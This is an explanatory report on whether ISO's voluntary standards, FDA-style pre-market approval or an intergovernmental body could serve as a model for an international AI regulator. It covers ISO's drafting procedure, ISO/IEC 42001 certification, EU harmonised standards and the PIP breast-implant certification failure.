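# ISO Standards and FDA-Style Approval as Models for an International AI Regulator

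## What ISO, the FDA and an intergovernmental regulator each do

Proposals for regulating artificial intelligence often use the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as models. ISO publishes technical standards, which set requirements or methods that companies follow voluntarily unless a law or contract obliges them to. The FDA keeps new drugs and some medical devices off the US market until it has reviewed evidence that they are safe and effective. An international AI regulator would have to be an intergovernmental body, which states create by agreement and which has only the powers they give it. Neither model has this legal form, because ISO's members are not states and the FDA belongs to a single state. It is therefore an open question how much of either design would work internationally, and whether a body built that way could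 enforce its decisions on companies and governments that object.

One argument for an international regulator is that AI risks cross borders. A company can train a model in one country and offer it over the internet to users in most others. Cihon (2019) adds in *Standards for AI Governance* that countries competing to attract AI companies may speed up development without adding oversight, which can end in a race to the bottom. The laboratories working on advanced systems are spread around the world, and their safety procedures vary widely.

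A new institution is only one possible response. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals, also covers national rules with effects abroad (such as export controls on AI chips), applying existing international law, and adapting existing organisations. According to the review, states have lately tended to extend old norms and institutions rather than found new ones, and US policy has been moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements. A new regulator with real powers would go against these trends.

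Many of the proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) add in *An FDA for AI?* that these models usually cost more to develop, lend themselves to misuse as well as ordinary use, and carry risks for society at large. A developer is the organisation that trains a model. A deployer uses the model in a product or service, such as a bank that builds a customer assistant on another firm's model. One company can be both. Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, so they can change or withdraw it later. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall those copies, even if a regulator orders it to.

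### Three kinds of body in law

ISO began in February 1947, after 25 national standards bodies met at a conference in London the previous October. Under the 2026 edition of its statutes, it is a not-for-profit, non-governmental association under the Swiss Civil Code, with its seat in Geneva. Each country can have one member. Full membership depends on how broadly a body represents standardisation in its country, and the body need not be part of the government. The World Economic Forum's *International Organization for Standardization (ISO)* puts the membership at 173 national bodies, and the full members among them have one vote each. ISO says most of its money comes from selling its standards.

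Under Article 4.2 of ISO's statutes, an approved International Standard is a recommendation that each member is free to follow or not. Members do have to comply with the decisions of ISO's Council, its governing board, which can suspend some of their rights or expel them for cause. But these decisions are internal rules of the association and don't oblige members to follow its standards.

The FDA is a US federal agency whose powers come mainly from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Its best-known power comes from the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, which forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect for it. The ban applies to the seller, so the FDA can keep a drug off the market without proving that it is dangerous.

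The FDA cannot litigate on its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, a legal survey for the US Congress. When the agency finds a violation that calls for a seizure, an injunction, a civil penalty or a prosecution, it refers the case to the Department of Justice, whose lawyers ultimately decide whether to go to court. Prosecutors do not have to show a guilty mind to establish a criminal violation, and intentional or repeated violations can bring years in prison.

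The FDA depends on customs officers to alert it when regulated foreign goods arrive at a port. FDA's *Shipment Admissibility* guidance explains that the agency can turn away a drug that merely appears to be unapproved, adulterated or misbranded. Customs then issues the refusal and destroys any goods the importer has not re-exported within 90 days. The Congressional Research Service recounts a case that shows why such controls are needed. In 2008, counterfeit heparin, a blood thinner, arrived from China and caused at least 80 deaths in the United States, and contaminated products turned up in the drug supplies of at least ten other countries. The FDA's legal remedy for a bad foreign product is to stop it at the border, but an AI model that users reach over the internet does not have to pass through a port or mail facility as a drug does.

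An intergovernmental body has less freedom than a private association and no state behind it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of International Organizations* define an international organisation as one established by a treaty or another instrument of international law, with its own legal personality. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons would breach its obligations under international law. The court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, in its *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. It reasoned that international organisations, unlike states, do not have general competence. They have the powers their founders gave them, plus any implied powers they need to achieve their objectives. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but the legality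 of their use was outside its mandate.

The ruling was not unanimous, and Judge Weeramantry thought the question fell squarely within the WHO's concerns. But by the majority's reasoning, a general mission to make AI safe would be a weak foundation for a power to forbid the release of a particular model. The founding states would do better to write that power into the treaty.

National agencies face similar limits. In 1996 the FDA issued rules on cigarettes because it considered nicotine a drug, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given it that jurisdiction. Congress could grant the authority by itself, and did so in a 2009 statute. An international regulator whose mandate proved too narrow would have to ask its member states to broaden it, including any whose companies it was trying to restrain.

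### Four powers

Writing rules, checking compliance, permitting or forbidding an activity, and punishing violations are four powers that different bodies can hold. Discussions of an "FDA for AI" or an "ISO for AI" often conflate them.

| Power | ISO | FDA | Intergovernmental body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Yes, as recommendations | Yes, within the limits Congress sets | If its treaty says so |
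| Checking compliance | No; independent certifiers do it | Yes, through inspections and review of test data | If its treaty says so; nuclear inspectors are the usual example |
| Permitting or forbidding | No | Yes, before sale and at the border | If its treaty says so |
| Punishing | No, apart from measures against its own members | Partly; the heavier penalties need the Justice Department and the courts | If its treaty says so, and largely through member states |

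ISO holds only one of the four in full. It issues no certificates, although people often call companies "ISO certified", and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Certification is a written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation, which is not compulsory, is formal recognition that the certifier itself works to international standards. Someone who suspects a false certificate should complain first to the certifier that issued it. ISO offers to help the parties talk, but does not guarantee a resolution.

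The FDA's power to require tests is hard to separate from its power to veto products. Carpenter and Ezell call its method approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. If the regulator couldn't require tests, it would have to guess when to use its veto. The veto also strengthens the tests, since a company that needs the regulator's consent has reason to test more than it otherwise would, and to do so in the way the regulator prefers. The company also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because much of its future profit depends on drugs it has yet to submit. An international body that adopted the FDA's tests without its veto would lose most of these incentives.

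### How the comparison arose

Proposals for an FDA for AI date to 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that works on AI policy. Its examples include Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms*, which compared opaque algorithms to complex drugs and argued that dangerous algorithms could cause crises like those in the FDA's history. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell also wanted drug-style trials, but with triggers to determine which code needed review, since the FDA regulates medicines far more strictly than nutritional supplements. These proposals were mostly for domestic regulation.

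Cihon argued in 2019 that governing AI through international standards did not necessarily require a new institution, because ISO and the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, could already bring experts to agreement and spread the result across countries. Enforcement would come from governments, treaties and large customers. Cihon thought a specialised treaty organisation might well suit AI but did not propose a design for one, and noted that it could take over existing standards if it were ever created. Cihon also acknowledged that the leading AI laboratories most worried about safety were conspicuously absent from the standards committees.

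Both lines of thought came up at a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI oversight on 16 May 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy asked them what reforms they would make. Marcus first proposed "a safety-review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment", and then a nimble agency to monitor what followed (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*). Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, together with safety standards and independent audits. His proposals cover all four powers, with the loss of the licence as the punishment.

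Marcus also called for a worldwide organisation to set standards that every AI developer would have to follow, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). He suggested a neutral body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but focused on AI safety. He wanted a new federal agency to review systems before release, so the best-known call for an FDA-like regime kept that review in the United States and made rule-writing international. A few weeks before the hearing, Marcus and Anka Reuel had argued in *The Economist* for an international agency for AI, and Marcus later recalled that Altman endorsed the idea in front of the senators. In written answers the following month, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), Marcus named the speed of AI relative to that of government as the fundamental challenge, which is a difficulty for both the federal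 agency and the international one.

The licensing idea quickly drew opposition. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called it a recipe for technological stagnation. The AI Now Institute saw promise in making companies vet their systems before release, but feared that certification would be superficial and that the industry would influence the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell had a more basic complaint, that the debate had relied largely on vague metaphors. They pointed out that "FDA-like" usually refers to a function that dozens of national and regional regulators now perform.

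### Coordination bodies and enforcement bodies

*International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new international AI institutions into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and setting norms, coordinating policy and regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits or access. It places ISO under norm-setting, with other bodies that issue non-binding guidelines. The FDA falls outside the scheme because it is a national agency, but licensing, its characteristic power, belongs under enforcement, together with bans, export controls and inspections. Under this scheme, ISO and the FDA are therefore models for different jobs rather than rival versions of one institution.

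Coordination lies between them. This model covers bodies that align national policies, help states carry them out, or certify that industries or whole jurisdictions meet agreed standards. Common examples are the World Trade Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The category is loosely defined, and the review includes in it Rumman Chowdhury's proposal for a global body on generative AI that could make binding decisions and even halt the use of a model. Those powers are closer to the FDA's than to ISO's. Among the enforcement proposals, the closest to an international FDA comes from the campaign group PauseAI, whose agency would have to approve both deployments and new training runs above a certain size. Most enforcement proposals are modeled instead on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor compliance with nuclear agreements.

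The objections also differ by model. Critics of consensus-building bodies say that broad membership makes them slow and pushes them towards the weakest terms every member will accept, and that nonbinding agreements may have little effect. Bodies that set rules for states to adopt have to update them fast enough and give governments a reason to join. On willingness to join, the review cites von Ingersleben's finding, relevant to ISO, that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on AI standards in transnational standards organisations, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards for AI in international ones. ISO's members may agree more easily partly because none of them has to obey the result. If so, a treaty that made the same standards binding could lose some of the cooperation that produced them.

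## How ISO writes a standard

ISO's members agree on a standard through a fixed series of drafts, comments and votes. ISO shares this procedure with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, and the two organisations write AI standards together. ISO/IEC (2026) set out the steps in a joint rulebook, the Directives. In a May circular, ISO (2026) told its members that the current edition would replace the older rules on 5 October 2026.

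Each ISO committee writes standards on its own subject. A national standards body can choose to join a committee as a participating member, join as an observing member, or not join. Participating members must vote and contribute, while observing members may comment and attend meetings.

### From proposal to publication

| Stage | Document | What has to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Outline or early draft | The committee explores whether a subject is ready | 24 months |
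| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting say yes, and enough of them offer experts | 12-week vote, or 8 weeks in some cases |
| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group of experts agrees on a text | No fixed length |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment until the chair finds consensus | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies may vote | 12 weeks |
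| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies may vote again | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office corrects errors and publishes | 6 weeks |
| Review | Published standard | The committee confirms, revises or withdraws it | Within 5 years for a first edition |

National bodies, other committees and some partner organisations can propose a new standard. In committees with more than 16 participating members, at least five of the members that vote for the proposal must also commit experts to the project. ISO's technical management board can waive this rule where only a few members have the necessary knowledge. The exception could matter for standards on frontier models, because few countries have companies that train them.

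Most of the technical argument takes place at the committee stage. Drafts circulate until the chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group of stakeholders. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition, and if it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they can record the objection and carry on, though the objector may appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote can decide. These rules give the chair considerable discretion and protect a minority less than the word "consensus" suggests.

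To pass, the enquiry draft then needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports 49 participating members in SC 42, the joint committee on AI. If all of them voted yes or no and nobody else voted, 13 votes against would defeat a draft, since 13 is just over a quarter of 49. No country has a veto, so a standard could pass even if both the United States and China objected.

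A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, the draft normally goes to a final vote under the same thresholds, with no further technical changes allowed. If a draft fails, the committee can revise it, publish it as a less authoritative document, or drop it.

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks if each draft circulates once. Much of the remaining time goes into writing the text and answering comments, since committees have to respond to all of them. Until October 2026, committees could choose between development tracks of different lengths, which ISO measured from the date members approved the proposal. In 2024 ISO/TC 154 moved its revision of a directory of trade data from the 24-month track to the 36-month one, according to the committee's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024).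 The new schedule allowed nearly 16 months to reach a committee draft, seven more to reach the enquiry vote, nine to submit a final draft and four to publish it.

ISO now sets a single limit of 36 months for a project to reach the approval stage. The limit can be extended once, by up to 12 months, and the central office automatically cancels any project that misses it. The remaining steps can take another 24 weeks, so a standard that used all the time allowed would be published about three and a half years after members accepted the project, or four and a half with the extension.

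The rules for reviewing published standards change in May 2027. From then on, users can expect each document to stay the same until its "stability date". This date can be at most five years away for a first edition, but each later confirmation can last up to 12 years. An AI standard could in principle go 17 years without a change, although the committee can start a revision whenever it sees a need.

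Committees also have quicker options. When a subject is still developing, they can issue a Technical Specification, which skips the enquiry vote but still needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote. For urgent needs, they can issue a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority. It expires after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document.

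### Who takes part

Each country has one vote, but working groups of individual experts write the text. National bodies appoint most of these experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than as official representatives. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, describes most standards bodies as industry-led. The Directives count travel and experts' time among the costs of the system, and companies whose products a standard will affect have an obvious reason to cover these costs. SC 42 reports more than 800 experts but does not break the figure down by employer, so it's hard to say how large industry's share is in AI.

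A poorer country has the same vote as the United States, but may have no experts to send. A participating member can lose that status if it misses two committee meetings in a row and has no expert taking part in the committee's work, or if it fails to vote. The Directives encourage remote attendance and forbid hosts to charge a participation fee, which reduces the expense. More than a third of the national bodies in SC 42 come from developing countries, enough to defeat a draft if they voted together. But without experts in the working groups, they have much less influence over what the draft contains. Their companies and regulators must also pay to read most of the finished standards.

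Civil society groups can take part as liaison organisations. ISO lists Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and UNESCO among those that work with SC 42. These three can propose new standards and nominate experts, but cannot vote. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, takes part only in working groups. Members of the public can comment through their national body. ISO explains to consumers that this body circulates the enquiry draft and uses the responses to decide its vote.

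Safety researchers can take part in writing a standard only if a national body or a liaison organisation appoints them, although a working group can invite a guest to up to two meetings. Cihon noted that leading AI laboratories were absent from the committees, and in 2019 suggested that the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, consider becoming a liaison. Both the Partnership and MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, have since become liaisons.

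### The committee on AI

ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, created SC 42 in 2017, and SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Both the United States and China are members. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and the chair, Wael Diab, is also from the United States. The chair has no vote, and both the chair and the secretariat must set national positions aside.

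SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 6 published standards, 22 in development and 31 participating members for the committee. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, and another 26 national bodies were observers.

SC 42's early publications mostly defined common terms for AI. Later ones cover data quality, unwanted bias, explainability and the robustness of neural networks. The projects it added in the year to September 2025 include work on AI incident reporting, the risks of generative AI and a series on testing AI systems. Frontier models don't appear on its list of new projects. In the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 plan, artificial general intelligence appears only as a potential topic for one working group, five or more years away.

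This partly reflects how ISO chooses its work. According to the 2024 policy brief, ISO and IEC respond to needs that their members identify and don't set their own agenda. The Directives let the Secretary-General propose a standard, but the participating members have to approve it. An international regulator would need more control over its agenda to make rules for a danger that the industry had not asked it to address.

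### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that sets out how an organisation should run itself. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025), SC 42 designed it to align with ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for information security.

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to adopt an AI policy and make people responsible for carrying it out. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and consider how they could affect individuals and society. The standard lists safeguards, and the organisation has to justify which it uses and which it leaves out. It also has to keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong.

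These requirements apply equally to a bank with an AI customer assistant and a laboratory that trains frontier models. Each organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two laboratories could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk. An auditor can check that a laboratory assessed the risk of its model helping someone build a weapon and followed its own procedure, but the standard does not set a level of risk at which the auditor should refuse certification.

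The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the publications of the year to September 2024. Two supporting documents followed in the next year. ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations. Guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001 was still in preparation in September 2025.

### Performance standards and the science behind them

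A performance standard sets a level that a product must meet, however its manufacturer is managed. A helmet standard, for example, can specify how hard an impact the helmet must absorb. An equivalent standard for a frontier model might limit how much the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

Frontier AI safety probably needs both management standards and standards that set limits for models. A management standard can cover whether a company guards its trained parameters against theft, reports incidents honestly and lets its safety staff delay a release, which testing a model cannot show. A regulator that had to permit or forbid individual models would also need a way to judge them, and a published limit would help it treat companies from different countries alike.

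To set such a limit, experts need a test that gives similar results in different laboratories, and evidence that links the score to real harm. The policy brief on AI safety institutes distinguishes how important a standard is from how mature the science behind it is. It reports that in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considered shared testing practices and incident response plans ready for standardisation, but thought that techniques for interpreting and explaining models needed more basic research. Agreement on how to run and report tests was therefore closer than agreement on what goes on inside a model, and neither would settle how much danger a regulator should accept.

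SC 42 has done some work on measurement. BSI, the British standards body, lists a 2022 Technical Specification on assessing how well machine-learning models classify things and a 2024 one on the controllability of automated systems. Neither sets a limit on the dangerous capabilities of a frontier model. SC 42 plans to have an introduction to its AI testing standards within 36 months and a standard for testing systems that keep learning in five years or more. ISO allows for slow measurement work by not counting the time laboratories spend comparing test results towards a project's deadline.

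### Which countries could set frontier standards

Cihon argued, partly from precedent, that standards could be a route to global coordination. International standards had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries, and companies had borne significant costs to meet environmental ones. Cihon also expected standards to build trust between rivals, because a laboratory that publicly commits to a standard tells its competitors something about its practices without publishing its models. Governments can then build on shared definitions and measurements, as they did when the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol.

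Cihon conceded that standards would also make AI development more efficient, which worried people who feared a race between laboratories. Cihon thought the standards should therefore include safety practices and a means of enforcing them. But market pressure would not be enough to spread standards for fundamental research, which is far from any sale. This is a serious gap for frontier safety, because developers make important decisions about training and internal use before a customer sees the product.

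The 2024 policy brief discusses which of three groups of countries should write such standards. It compares them by how quickly they could respond to changes in AI, how widely others would trust their standards, and how much technical expertise they would have.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
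| United States and China, possibly with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| A global group like SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and one example, interpretability, is odd because the US standards agency thought the subject was not ready for standards. The comparison still exposes a problem, because the brief assigns safety thresholds, which an international regulator would badly need, to the group with the least legitimacy. China is not in that group, so Chinese companies would face limits that their government had no part in setting. SC 42 includes China but is rated low on both speed and expertise.

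Having governments as members wouldn't necessarily help. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, also wants a larger role in AI standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports criticism that weak procedures there have let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some major US companies, have left. The paper considers ISO and IEC more promising, partly because they are independent of governments.

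The brief does not treat its three groups as exclusive, and SC 42 has since moved closer to incident response, which the brief assigned to the United States and China. By September 2025, the committee had a project on reporting AI incidents.

The Directives also offer a way to combine a small group's speed with SC 42's wider membership. Cihon suggested that experts could develop some standards independently and later transfer them to an international body. Under the 2026 rules, a committee chair can call an eight-week vote on adopting an outside organisation's published document as a Publicly Available Specification. Safety institutes could write a frontier standard and put it to all of SC 42 this way. Adoption would need only a simple majority of the participating members voting, though the standard would still be voluntary.

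## How voluntary standards acquire legal force

Since ISO neither certifies nor punishes companies, its standards become binding only when someone else requires them. A customer can refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier, a legislature can write a standard into law, and a trade agreement can require governments to use international standards when they regulate.

### Certification and accreditation

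A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, hires a private certifier to audit it. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) in Britain or the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, may assess the certifier. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, sits above these bodies, and ISO says it has taken over the roles of two older accreditation bodies. The association's framework gives buyers in one country some reason to trust certificates from another.

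ISO writes the rules that certifiers follow. Certifiers that audit AI management use ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) published the second standard because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles matters such as data quality and transparency.

According to KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), the audit begins by defining which AI systems, offices and services the certificate will cover. Auditors first read the company's documents to see whether its policies and controls meet the standard. They then check that the company follows them by interviewing staff, examining controls in the technical systems and reviewing internal audit results. The company has to correct any failures before it gets the certificate, which lasts three years, with surveillance audits every year. The controls come from an annex to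 the standard, which contains 38 of them under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

A certificate need not cover everything a company does. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one in November 2024 for four named AI services, and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. Even for the services it covers, a certificate does not show that the AI itself is safe or secure, a point *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes about physical systems such as robotaxis. Anthropic, which trains frontier models, announced its own certificate in January 2025. Customers could take it as evidence that the company had a working system for managing AI risk, but Anthropic did not need a certifier's approval to release later models.

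A certifier can take a certificate away. DNV, a large certifier, lists its grounds in *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*. They include persistent failure to meet the requirements, refusal of a scheduled audit, unpaid fees, and evidence from the authorities that the company has broken relevant rules. DNV normally suspends a certificate first, often for up to six months, and withdraws it if the company does not fix the problem. The company usually has 21 days to appeal. After a withdrawal, it must stop using the certification mark, delete its copies of the certificate and stop referring to it. The company pays no fine and can keep selling the same product, so losing the certificate is serious only if the law or its customers require one.

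Accreditation bodies have similar power over certifiers, with similar limits. Under UKAS's *Sanctions* policy, a suspended certifier can't provide accredited services, but the certificates it has already issued normally remain valid unless it issued them incorrectly. UKAS publishes the names of sanctioned organisations but keeps the reasons confidential. Expulsions appear to be rare. ANAB lists nearly 80 withdrawals of accreditation between January 2020 and July 2026 and gives nonconformity as a reason for only one of them. It describes most of the others as voluntary, often because one certifier had bought another. The list doesn't show whether certifiers mostly do good work or whether those in trouble leave before ANAB removes them.

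Few organisations seem to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026 and notes that ISO keeps no official count. Even several times that number would be far below the totals for older management standards. According to Global STD (2025), ISO's survey for 2024 found 1,474,118 valid certificates for ISO 9001 (quality management) and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security).

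The standard is new, and *LAAF* (2026) dates the start of accredited certification to 2024–2025. BSI (2025) became the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for it in November 2025. BSI warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors, though as an accredited competitor it has a commercial interest in that warning. It also reported that 26% of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard, which a company can do without being audited.

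Certificates can also provide less assurance than they appear to. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) covers an anonymous whistleblower's accusation that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 and another security scheme and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. The accusation is unproven, but auditors who rely mainly on documents are vulnerable to this kind of fraud. AI developers, like other certified companies, also choose and pay their own auditors.

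### Standards in laws and contracts

A legislature or regulator can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a law or regulation. The FDA did this with ISO 13485, ISO's quality-management standard for medical devices. Since February 2026, FDA regulations have incorporated the 2016 edition by reference, so device makers that sell in the United States must follow it. The FDA still conducts its own inspections and does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of one. Because the rule specifies the edition, a revision by ISO will not change US law unless the FDA amends the rule. This prevents a private association from rewriting US regulations, but it could leave companies bound to an outdated text.

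Lawmakers can also make compliance with a standard a legal defence. Under an AI law that Texas passed in 2025, a company that discovers a violation through its own internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or with another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would be an obvious candidate. Following no framework is not itself an offence, but it leaves a company in a weaker position if it is accused of a violation.

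Governments are also large customers and can require suppliers to meet standards in their contracts. The Agreement on Government Procurement, which binds only the World Trade Organization members that have joined it, requires public buyers to base technical specifications on international standards where appropriate. A ministry could therefore ask AI suppliers for a certificate of compliance with such a standard without new legislation. This gives it leverage only over companies that want its business.

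### Harmonised standards and the EU AI Act

The European Union gives standards legal force while leaving them formally voluntary. Under an approach adopted in 1985, EU legislators set general safety requirements for a product and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies. The AI Act applies this approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit.

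The European Commission first asks standards bodies to write a standard that covers particular requirements of the law. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies and committees. Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not draft the text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews the finished standard. If the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the document becomes a harmonised standard.

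Publication creates a presumption of conformity. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the law presumes that a system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that this shifts the burden of proof. For example, if a company that sells software for sorting job applications follows the harmonised standard on data quality, an authority that objects to its data must show that the system still breaks the law. The company may use its own method instead, but it must then demonstrate that the method satisfies the act.

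The presumption can also spare a company an outside audit. Under the act, most providers of high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment may assess their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise they need a notified body, a certifier that a national government has designated to assess products under EU law.

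CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the act. The standard sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The other standards are late. Meanwhile, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has amended the act. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and vehicles. The duties apply from those dates even if the standards are not ready.

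A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European Commission asked for a separate European standard because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the act requires. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 to have done much of the required work, but without the legal benefit. Companies that sell worldwide may therefore need to satisfy two overlapping standards. An international regulator would face the same problem if it adopted ISO's text and its member states didn't consider that text strict enough for their own laws.

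The Commission has a fallback if the standards bodies fail. The European Commission's *Article 41* page sets out when it may write common specifications, which are technical rules of its own. It must first have requested a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards missed the deadline;
- they dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights;
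- they did not comply with the request.

There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none likely to appear there within a reasonable period. The Commission then consults an advisory forum and puts its draft to a committee of member states.

Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. The Commission has to repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. This gives standards bodies a reason to finish their work, since a public authority can otherwise take over. ISO has no such authority behind it. An international regulator could benefit from the power to write specifications itself, even if it left most of the drafting to ISO.

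A private standard becomes harder to treat as private property as it gains legal weight. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and annulled the Commission's refusal to give two nonprofit organisations access to four of them. Many European standards reproduce ISO texts, and ISO depends on selling those texts, so a regulator that made ISO standards binding might have to pay for free public access to them.

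This mechanism is mostly unused for frontier models. Articles 40 and 41 both allow for standards on general-purpose models, but the standards being prepared concern high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models instead have a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. The Commission supervises these developers directly under separate powers.

### The PIP breast implants

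The European system has relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s, and its best-known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Breast implants needed approval before sale from one of these certifiers, known as notified bodies, and a manufacturer could choose one anywhere in the EU. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which assessed its quality system from 1997 and examined the design of its implants.

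PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV, the certifier. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records, which might have shown purchases of the wrong silicone, and never had the implants tested.

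The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, and took the implants off the market. By then, 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received them, by common estimates. A British government review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic in the long term. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013.

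Patients also sued TÜV, which answered that PIP had deceived it and that its job did not include testing the gel. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply. National courts could still decide whether a certifier had been negligent, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been.

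The FDA had inspected the same factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline implants in the United States. It found serious manufacturing failings and sent the company a warning letter. The letter did not concern the silicone gel, so it does not prove that FDA inspectors would have caught the later fraud. But the letter was public, and neither TÜV nor the European authorities stopped PIP's sales in response.

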